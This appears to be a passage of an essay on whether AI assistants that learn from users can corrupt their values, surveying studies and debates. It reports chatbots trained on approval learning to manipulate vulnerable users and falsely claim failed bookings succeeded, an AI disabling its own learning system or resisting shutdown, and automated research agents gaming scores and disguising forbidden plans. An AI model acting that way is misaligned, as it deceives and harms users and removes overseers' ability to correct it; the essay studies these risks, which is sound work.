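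Learning Bob's preferences once, at the start, protects him only if he isn't yet a conspiracy theorist. If he already is, the AI will keep him one, and if he lost interest by chance, it would try to win him back. Asking him again later wouldn't necessarily help, because if he were still a conspiracy theorist, he would say he wanted more conspiracy theories. This is a serious problem for an approach that relies on continued feedback, because the feedback would be sincere and the AI would be following it correctly.

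A narrow assistant might avoid the problem by planning only a short way ahead. Over H steps, Bob's AI scores 100H − 200 on the real-time objective if it always intervenes and 10H if it does nothing, so intervening scores higher only when the AI plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a class of cases in which the change is permanent. If the person's average reward after the change would be higher than the best average available without it, the real-time objective will favour making the change once the AI plans far enough ahead.

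But a short planning horizon has its own risks. Clickbait gets more attention at first but later makes people trust the recommendations less, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

Diana signed up for a personal trainer, but Bob never asked anyone to change his mind. The model can't represent this difference directly because its reward functions don't score changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation. An AI could treat Bob and Diana differently if it could ask people beforehand which kinds of influence they would accept.

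Prior consent doesn't solve every case. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She agreed to the refusal in advance but now objects to it. People deal with conflicts like this all the time without a general theory, and Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that machines could learn to make similarly acceptable compromises.

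### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

The examples of Bob and Diana show what an AI would gain by influencing people, but not whether ordinary training would lead it to do so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the model's replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best and worst conversations, then collected new ones.

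They used four kinds of conversation:

- Users described a harmful wish, such as taking drugs again, and the chatbot learned to encourage it.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed. The chatbot learned to claim that it had worked, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the bad consequences.
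- Users asked political questions, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

Most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version of the first setting in which only 2% of users would reward this. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them.

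If 98 of every 100 users reward good advice and the other two reward encouragement, a system that gives everyone good advice earns 98 thumbs up per 100 users. A system that encourages only those two, and gives everyone else good advice, earns 100. Someone who checked 20 conversations at random from the second system would have a 67% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The remedies they tried only partly worked. Mixing in safety examples made little difference in the first setting, even when they were up to three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to discourage people from travelling instead, which was harder to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original.

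Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, and it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. But if it does, an AI could be trying to help by its own account and still be manipulating people, so its stated intentions would be poor evidence that it is safe.

All the users were simulated, and the experimenters made some of them easy to manipulate. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can learn to exploit people who reward bad advice. It doesn't show how many such people there are, or whether the advice would change their values. Williams and colleagues admit that the setting about trying something harmful was unrealistic.

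A defender of narrow learning could reply that users' approval is especially bad feedback. Williams and colleagues partly agree. A chatbot usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But a personal assistant needs to know a lot about its user, which also makes the user's weaknesses easier to exploit.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

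Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for signs of harmful influence among real users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. On a test set, more than 95% of the models' severity ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

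The researchers distinguished between the potential for harm and signs that harm had occurred. A conversation had the potential to distort someone's value judgements if, for example, she kept asking Claude whether she was in the wrong, and Claude called her partner "toxic" and told her to leave without helping her work out what she wanted. Severe potential for harm was rare, and the most common kind, the potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). But moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

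Researchers found signs of actual harm to users' beliefs in 0.048% of conversations with Claude, including some in which users adopted conspiracy theories and acted on them. In another 0.018%, people had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then saying "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases in which Claude had actually distorted someone's value judgements.

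Finding no such cases in 1.5 million conversations would mean that the rate was almost certainly below about two in a million only if their method caught every case. The method could recognise a distortion only if the user expressed regret or resentment in the same conversation, so it would miss someone who came to approve of her new values, which is the case Dai was worried about. Sharma and colleagues themselves warn that people may not notice such a change for years.

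They also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average, and so did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or accepted value judgements that weren't their own, probably because many of them said they regretted it. This is some evidence from real people for the simulated experiments' assumption that users may approve of influence that harms them. But people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer.

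Sharma and colleagues got a more reassuring result in another test. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful answers, and used one of the models that score answers during Claude's training to choose among up to 32 replies. Choosing the highest-scoring reply didn't change the rate of harmful answers much. This scoring model didn't strongly favor answers that disempower people, but it didn't reliably prevent them either.

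The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations about personal matters became more common, but the share also rose within those topics. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the users' willingness to confide in Claude had changed. The study had no comparison group and didn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so it can't show that Claude changed people's values over time.

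### How long persuasion lasts

Experiments on persuasion can show cause and effect, because researchers randomly assign people to talk to an AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

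The AI models moved people's views by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Ordinary people moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters reached 9.7 after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up.

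This suggests that the AI mostly changed what people believed about each policy rather than what they cared about. The experiments didn't test this, since they measured agreement with policies, which depends on both beliefs and values. But if it is right, correcting the false claims might undo much of the harm, whereas correction wouldn't work on someone whose values had changed.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Relative to the comparison group, an AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

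In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated the policies, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The donors received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

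The result for donations is modest evidence against a change in values, because someone who had come to care more about children in poverty would probably have given more the second time as well. But most of the conversations lasted under 15 minutes, whereas a personal assistant might talk to its user every day for years. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effects. They hadn't planned the follow-up when they registered the original experiments.

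Even a lasting change can be for the better. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Most people would call this an improvement, and it is the reverse of what happened to Bob. Measuring only how far people's views moved and how long the change lasted would not distinguish the two cases.

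### What a decisive study would measure

Each existing study lacks something that another has. Williams and colleagues trained a model on feedback it could influence, but the feedback came from simulated users. Sharma and colleagues had real users but no comparison group. Hackenburg and colleagues had both, but they studied short conversations on single issues, with models that didn't learn from the people they persuaded.

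A better test would randomly assign people different assistants for a year or more, such as one trained on its users' approval and one that wasn't. A third group without an assistant would show how much people's values change anyway. To separate values from beliefs, researchers could hold the facts fixed and ask about trade-offs, such as how many jobs would justify clearing a forest that everyone agrees is home to endangered species. They would need to ask about many such choices, since a person can change her mind about one forest without her broader values changing.

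The researchers would also have to ask people at the start which changes in themselves they would welcome, and at the end what they thought of the changes that had happened.

| | Approves afterwards | Disapproves afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Would have approved beforehand** | No visible objection | Regrets a change she wanted |
| **Would have disapproved beforehand** | Disputed, like Bob and Diana | Recognises an unwelcome change |

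Sharma and colleagues searched for regret, which can identify only the cases on the right. To study the disputed cases, researchers could tell people how the assistant had influenced them, give them the best arguments for their old views, and, after several weeks without the assistant, ask again whether they approve of the change. If they no longer approved, that would be good evidence of corruption. If they still approved, the change might be an improvement, or corruption too thorough for a few weeks to undo.

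The top left cell isn't entirely safe either. The man who wants permanent certainty about God would approve before and after, but he might have given up the wish if he had kept thinking. To find cases like his, researchers could make some participants wait before their assistants grant such requests, and count how many change their minds.

Finally, the study would have to train new models on each group's feedback and compare what they learned. If few people were in the disputed group and the new models behaved alike, continued feedback would look fairly trustworthy, at least over a year. If many people were in that group and the models differed, developers would have to decide whether to train on people's earlier judgements or their later ones.

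## Whether the question of values can safely be left for later

Developers who can't tell whether an assistant has improved or corrupted its users' values might prefer to leave the hard questions about values until people are better able to answer them, and for now build AI systems that keep people safe and in control. Christiano's defence of narrow value learning relied on this possibility, and so did Shah's hope that a well-motivated AI would wait while its operators worked on philosophy.

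### The case for waiting

Leaving the question of values for later seems to sacrifice little. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano points out that astronomical events take billions of years, whereas our decisions make only a few decades' difference to when people could settle space. If the resources in space will last a billion years, a 50-year delay loses about one part in 20 million of them, while a wrong decision about how to use them could waste nearly all of them.

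An AI could also do useful work in the meantime. Money, energy, knowledge and security would help people with almost any values, so an AI can acquire them before its users know how they want to use them. In a comment on his essay, Christiano suggested that an AI could put itself in a good position to influence the world "and then ask the user later".

If people leave the question of values for later, an AI that has nothing to reflect on, such as one whose only goal is to make paperclips, could use the time to take over. Waiting safely therefore depends on what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later.

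The term "strategy stealing" comes from game theory. In some two-player games, an extra move can never hurt. The second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself. People's AI systems would "steal" a rival's plans without needing to spy on it, by searching for plans as the rival did and putting the money they made into those people's bank accounts instead.

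Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people with aligned AI control the other 99%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and as good at gaining influence. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much as the AI, so people together should expect to keep 99%. Christiano credited this argument to Jessica Taylor. He had no clean argument for the assumption itself, but thought it plausible enough to treat as a default while looking for ways it could fail.

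His readers were less convinced than he was. In a poll attached to the essay, 23 of them estimated the probability that the assumption is close enough to the truth to act on, giving answers from 5% to 75% with a median of 28%. Respondents chose to take part, so the poll mainly shows how much people who had thought about the assumption disagreed.

### How human values put people at a disadvantage

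Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. He worried most about a failure to align AI. If every very capable AI aimed to make paperclips, building one would be a good plan only for someone who also wanted paperclips. Several of the other failures could occur even if designers had solved alignment, because they come from what people value or from not knowing what they value.

Some goals are easier to pursue than human ones. In a comment on the essay, Lukas Finnveden noted that AI systems and institutions are easier to build for goals that are easy to check, and that groups can coordinate more easily around simple goals. A firm that wants revenue can measure its success every quarter, while a group that wants people to lead meaningful lives may not know for decades whether it has succeeded.

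The damage depends on whether such an advantage occurs once or persists. Christiano thought that an unaligned AI that cared more than people about the distant future would gain only a one-time advantage. With invented growth rates, the AI's share of all resources would change like this:

| | At the start | After 100 years | After 480 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides grow by 5% a year | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
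| People first spend half of what they have, then both grow by 5% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| People grow by 4% a year and the AI by 5% | 1% | 2.6% | 50% | 99.3% |

A small but lasting disadvantage would therefore ruin a plan to wait for centuries, even if people began with almost everything. Wei Dai thought Christiano was also too quick to dismiss one-time losses. If people would care much more about the long term after reflection, they could lose a large part of the future's potential value through what they spend now. In the second row, if people spent 99% of their resources instead of half, the AI's share would rise to about 50%.

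People who don't yet know what they want must also survive until they find out. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague, and people could not copy that threat as easily. Christiano mentioned putting people in cold storage and reviving them later, which he thought would work but would make most people very unhappy. He almost certainly didn't expect it to be necessary.

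A rival could exploit the same weakness through manipulation. If an AI's goal is whatever Paul wants, the rival can redirect the AI by changing Paul's mind. Paul could protect himself by talking to nobody, but he wants to stay in touch with other people and may need their help to think. In the experiments on persuasion, most of an AI's effect on people's opinions faded within months, but those experiments tested single conversations, not years of effort by a determined rival.

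Christiano also considered changes in values from one generation to the next. A sixteenth-century nobleman with very specific wishes for the future could do little to make his descendants share them. But if he expected later generations to be wiser, he only had to make sure nobody did anything rash. Christiano was inclined to trust future generations in the same way, and worried about generational change perhaps a tenth as much as about other changes in values. He was less comfortable with changes caused by genetic engineering.

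### How much an AI must understand while it waits

Dai saw a conflict between respecting a user's present wishes and competing with an AI that plans far ahead. Resources include reputations, strategic locations and technologies that take years to develop, and a user may not realise which of these will matter. In the discussion of Dai's essay, Christiano answered that if the user expects other agents' resources to be more useful than her own, her AI should do what those agents are doing.

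Dai replied with the example of a chess player facing a superhuman AI. She can see that her opponent keeps getting better positions, but her only remedy is to let her own AI choose every move. This does her no harm in chess, because she is sure she wants to win. Outside chess, she would be handing over her decisions before she knew what she wanted, which is what waiting was supposed to avoid.

Dai also suspected Christiano of using "short-term preferences" in two senses. The phrase seemed to mean small aims, such as arranging an appointment, when Christiano argued that an AI would be safe, but aims as broad as gaining flexible influence when he argued that it could compete. Christiano explained that he mostly thought of narrow value learning as a step in training, where it could replace imitation. The AI that people finally used would learn from a still more capable AI and would serve their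 short-term preferences "on reflection".

A user may not be able to tell whether she is still in control, so Christiano wanted the AI to follow what she would count as control on reflection. This brings idealised values back into a plan that was meant to postpone them. It requires far less than a theory of everything she values, but the AI could still misjudge what she would count as control. Dai pointed out that it might decide, correctly or not, that on reflection she would want it to keep running, and then resist when she tried to switch it off. Christiano thought designers might want to make the AI accept correction in every case, even where she would not prefer this on reflection. That would protect her from the AI's mistakes about what she wants, but the AI would also accept some corrections she was wrong to make.

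Some decisions might be worse because an AI thought longer before making them. Dai suggested that an AI may need to make commitments early in its reasoning, before it works out how others will bargain with it. Finnveden replied that only some kinds of thinking would cause this problem. An AI could safely spend years designing better cooling for computers, but should perhaps avoid thinking about how to bargain with distant civilisations.

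### An AI that stops its own learning

Waiting also fails if the AI prevents its users from changing its goals later. Shah raised this problem himself in the *Value Learning* series. A system that maximises its current estimate of the reward has a reason to disable the part that would revise the estimate.

Suppose an AI estimates that building a motorway is worth 10 and planting a forest is worth 2. It expects a 30% chance that feedback will make it plant the forest. By its current estimate, leaving the learning system on is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, while disabling it guarantees 10. The AI would disable the learning system even if the feedback was going to be right.

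A reader replied that this depends on how designers build the system, and suggested three remedies:

- Designers could have the AI model feedback as something that nothing in the physical world can affect, so that it sees no way to influence how much feedback people give or what kind.
- The AI could learn that people disapprove of tampering so strongly that no gain would make up for it. It should also expect them to go on disapproving even if it altered their brains.
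- Rewards could count for more when the learning system is surer of them, which would give the AI a reason to keep that system running.

Shah had been thinking of a simple design without these features. He had not thought of the second suggestion before and found it promising. He also agreed that uncertainty could help, as it does in the off-switch game. If the AI treats feedback as evidence, it will expect to plant the forest only when the forest really is better. Suppose that in those cases the forest is worth 12 and the motorway 2. Leaving the learning system on is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6, while disabling it is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6.

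Each remedy has a weakness. An AI that thinks nothing physical can affect feedback has no reason to protect the building where people give that feedback. A penalty for tampering works only if the AI recognises every kind of tampering, including slowly changing what its users ask for. And an AI that is rewarded for being certain might prefer users whose answers are easy to predict.

### Losing control while each system does as asked

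People might lose control of their future even if they could correct every AI system they used. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of national income.

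If AI systems do most of the work, that need disappears and people's deliberate influence weakens too. Workers have little to gain from a strike if the company can replace them. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a state could replace them with machines that don't refuse orders.

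Kulveit and colleagues expect trouble in one part of society to spread to the others. Companies that gain from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more people. Attempts to help can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government supports everyone who has lost their job, people keep an income but come to rely on a state that no longer needs them.

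All of this could happen with every AI obeying its user. One assistant might cut a company's costs, another might find a ministry more revenue, and a third might help a candidate win an election by promising the company and the ministry what they want. Each user would be satisfied and could correct her own assistant, but no one could correct the combined result. People might grow richer while their share of economic power shrank, so a plan to gather resources first and decide later could seem to be going well. Kulveit and colleagues think that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

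Christiano had considered a similar danger from institutions, and thought it smaller than the danger from AI. He argued in his essay that a company with 10,000 employees may be much smarter than any one person, but most of its influence becomes wages and dividends for people to spend. Kulveit and colleagues would accept that this describes companies today. They worry about companies that no longer pay wages, so his argument is weakest in the case that concerns them.

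Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this kind of forecast as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He objects that such forecasts include only feedback that makes the risks worse. In his view, people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight back. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they will withdraw their money and it will fail, even if it was solvent. Fear of AI could likewise change events before the technology does. Jedlička calls a break caused by the expectation of advanced AI a "social singularity".

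Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and regulation, but mainly to explain why AI would weaken them. Jedlička is right that this leaves out what people might achieve while employers and governments still need them. His criticism makes permanent disempowerment less certain, but it doesn't make waiting much safer. He expects major social conflict, sudden reversals and countries that adopt AI at different speeds, and people would find it hard to think calmly about their values amid that.

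### Leaving the philosophy to AI

AI might make the wait short by answering the questions about values itself, or at least by helping people answer them. The argument about leaving these questions to wiser versions of ourselves depended on whether they could notice their own errors. If people turn to AI instead, they also have to judge whether it is good at philosophy, and they may not check before they rely on it.

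In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to release an AI until somebody has solved it. If a problem is obscure, they may release the AI anyway. Solving legible problems can therefore do harm, because it brings release forward and leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. Suppose it takes three years to stop an AI from lying and ten to learn how to protect its users' values, and leaders wait only for the first. If researchers solve the first problem in one year instead of three, nine years of work on the second will remain at release instead of seven.

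One commenter doubted that leaders would delay releasing AI systems even for problems they understood. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok became known as "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders will release AI systems regardless, solving legible problems does no harm, but obscure questions about values are even less likely to delay a release. Dai also gave what he took to be Christiano's counterargument, that researchers may have to solve some legible problems before they can make progress on obscure ones.

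The commenter who cited the Pentagon contract also argued, in the same discussion of Dai's essay, that most philosophical problems could wait until after artificial general intelligence was built, as long as it was corrigible. But the commenter warned that even if philosophers found the right answers and programmed them in, the public could demand that somebody use the AI's corrigibility to replace them with wrong ones. To prevent this, the commenter proposed making everyone in the world well off, searching for the people with the most talent for philosophy, and letting them work in isolation from public pressure. Later the commenter suggested forming 20 groups of philosophers, choosing one at random, and acting on its conclusions only after 30 years.

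To find the talented people, the commenter proposed a test of philosophical competence, checked against other people's opinions of who the best philosophers are. But if we could already rely on those opinions, we would be much less worried about philosophy. The same difficulty affects Dai's own hope, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), that future AI advisers might understand the problems that people overlook. Many of these problems are philosophical, so the advisers would have to be good at philosophy, a requirement he thinks researchers still neglect.

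### What automated researchers have shown

AI systems can already do some safety research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults in smaller language models, including deception, flattery and invented claims. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

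The best methods reduced all ten faults and worked on tests the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers on seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on every one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers had up to eight hours to produce an idea and no chance to revise it. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

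The score for each test was

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (best possible score − old score)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 on a scale with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. But for a question such as how much insect welfare should count, nobody knows what the best possible score would look like, and people disagree about which answers are improvements. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They add that without benchmarks, their agents would have nothing to improve against.

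Some parts of philosophy do allow tests. Researchers could plant errors in arguments and reward an AI for finding them, or penalise one whose moral verdicts change when somebody rewords the question. Chen and colleagues found that training against a single benchmark did not produce general improvement, whereas training against several did, so a varied set of tests might produce real skill. But people can only plant errors they already recognise, so an AI could learn to avoid all of them and still share a mistake that no philosopher has noticed.

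The agents also tended to follow the literature. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own honest answers, an approach that built on a well-known earlier technique. That was sensible because the score showed whether the technique worked. In ethics, the most common view in the literature might be wrong, and no score would reveal it.

Cheating would also be harder to detect. Chen and colleagues caught it in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, while others copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. A monitor could identify these tricks because the rules were explicit. But an AI that learned to write moral arguments its judges found agreeable would break no rule, and the judges might sincerely think it had become wiser.

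### Decisions that people would have to avoid

Waiting can work only if people keep the ability to act on whatever they eventually conclude. They would have to avoid several kinds of decision in the meantime:

- giving a large share of the world's resources to an AI whose goals nobody can change, which Christiano feared some people would do because it seemed a good idea at the time
- letting an AI disable the means by which people correct it
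- replacing human workers, officials and soldiers so completely that governments and companies no longer need people's consent
- making permanent changes to people's beliefs or motives, such as the certainty about God that one man wanted
- signing binding agreements between AI systems about how to divide the future
- allowing the extinction of humanity, or of species and cultures that nobody could restore
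- creating vast numbers of simulated minds that might be able to suffer

Competition makes several of these decisions hard to refuse. A country that keeps human soldiers may fear one that doesn't. Dai suggested that an unaligned AI might choose strategies that cause a great deal of suffering so that people with better values could not copy them. Christiano wasn't sure that this was possible. If it is, people who refuse to make such decisions will lose influence to those who don't care.

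People also need some values to write the list, since they have to decide which irreversible changes matter, and a later generation might think they chose badly. And some questions can't wait. A company that runs millions of copies of an AI that might be conscious has to decide now whether to keep running them, and it will be treating them well or badly before anyone has settled which it is doing.
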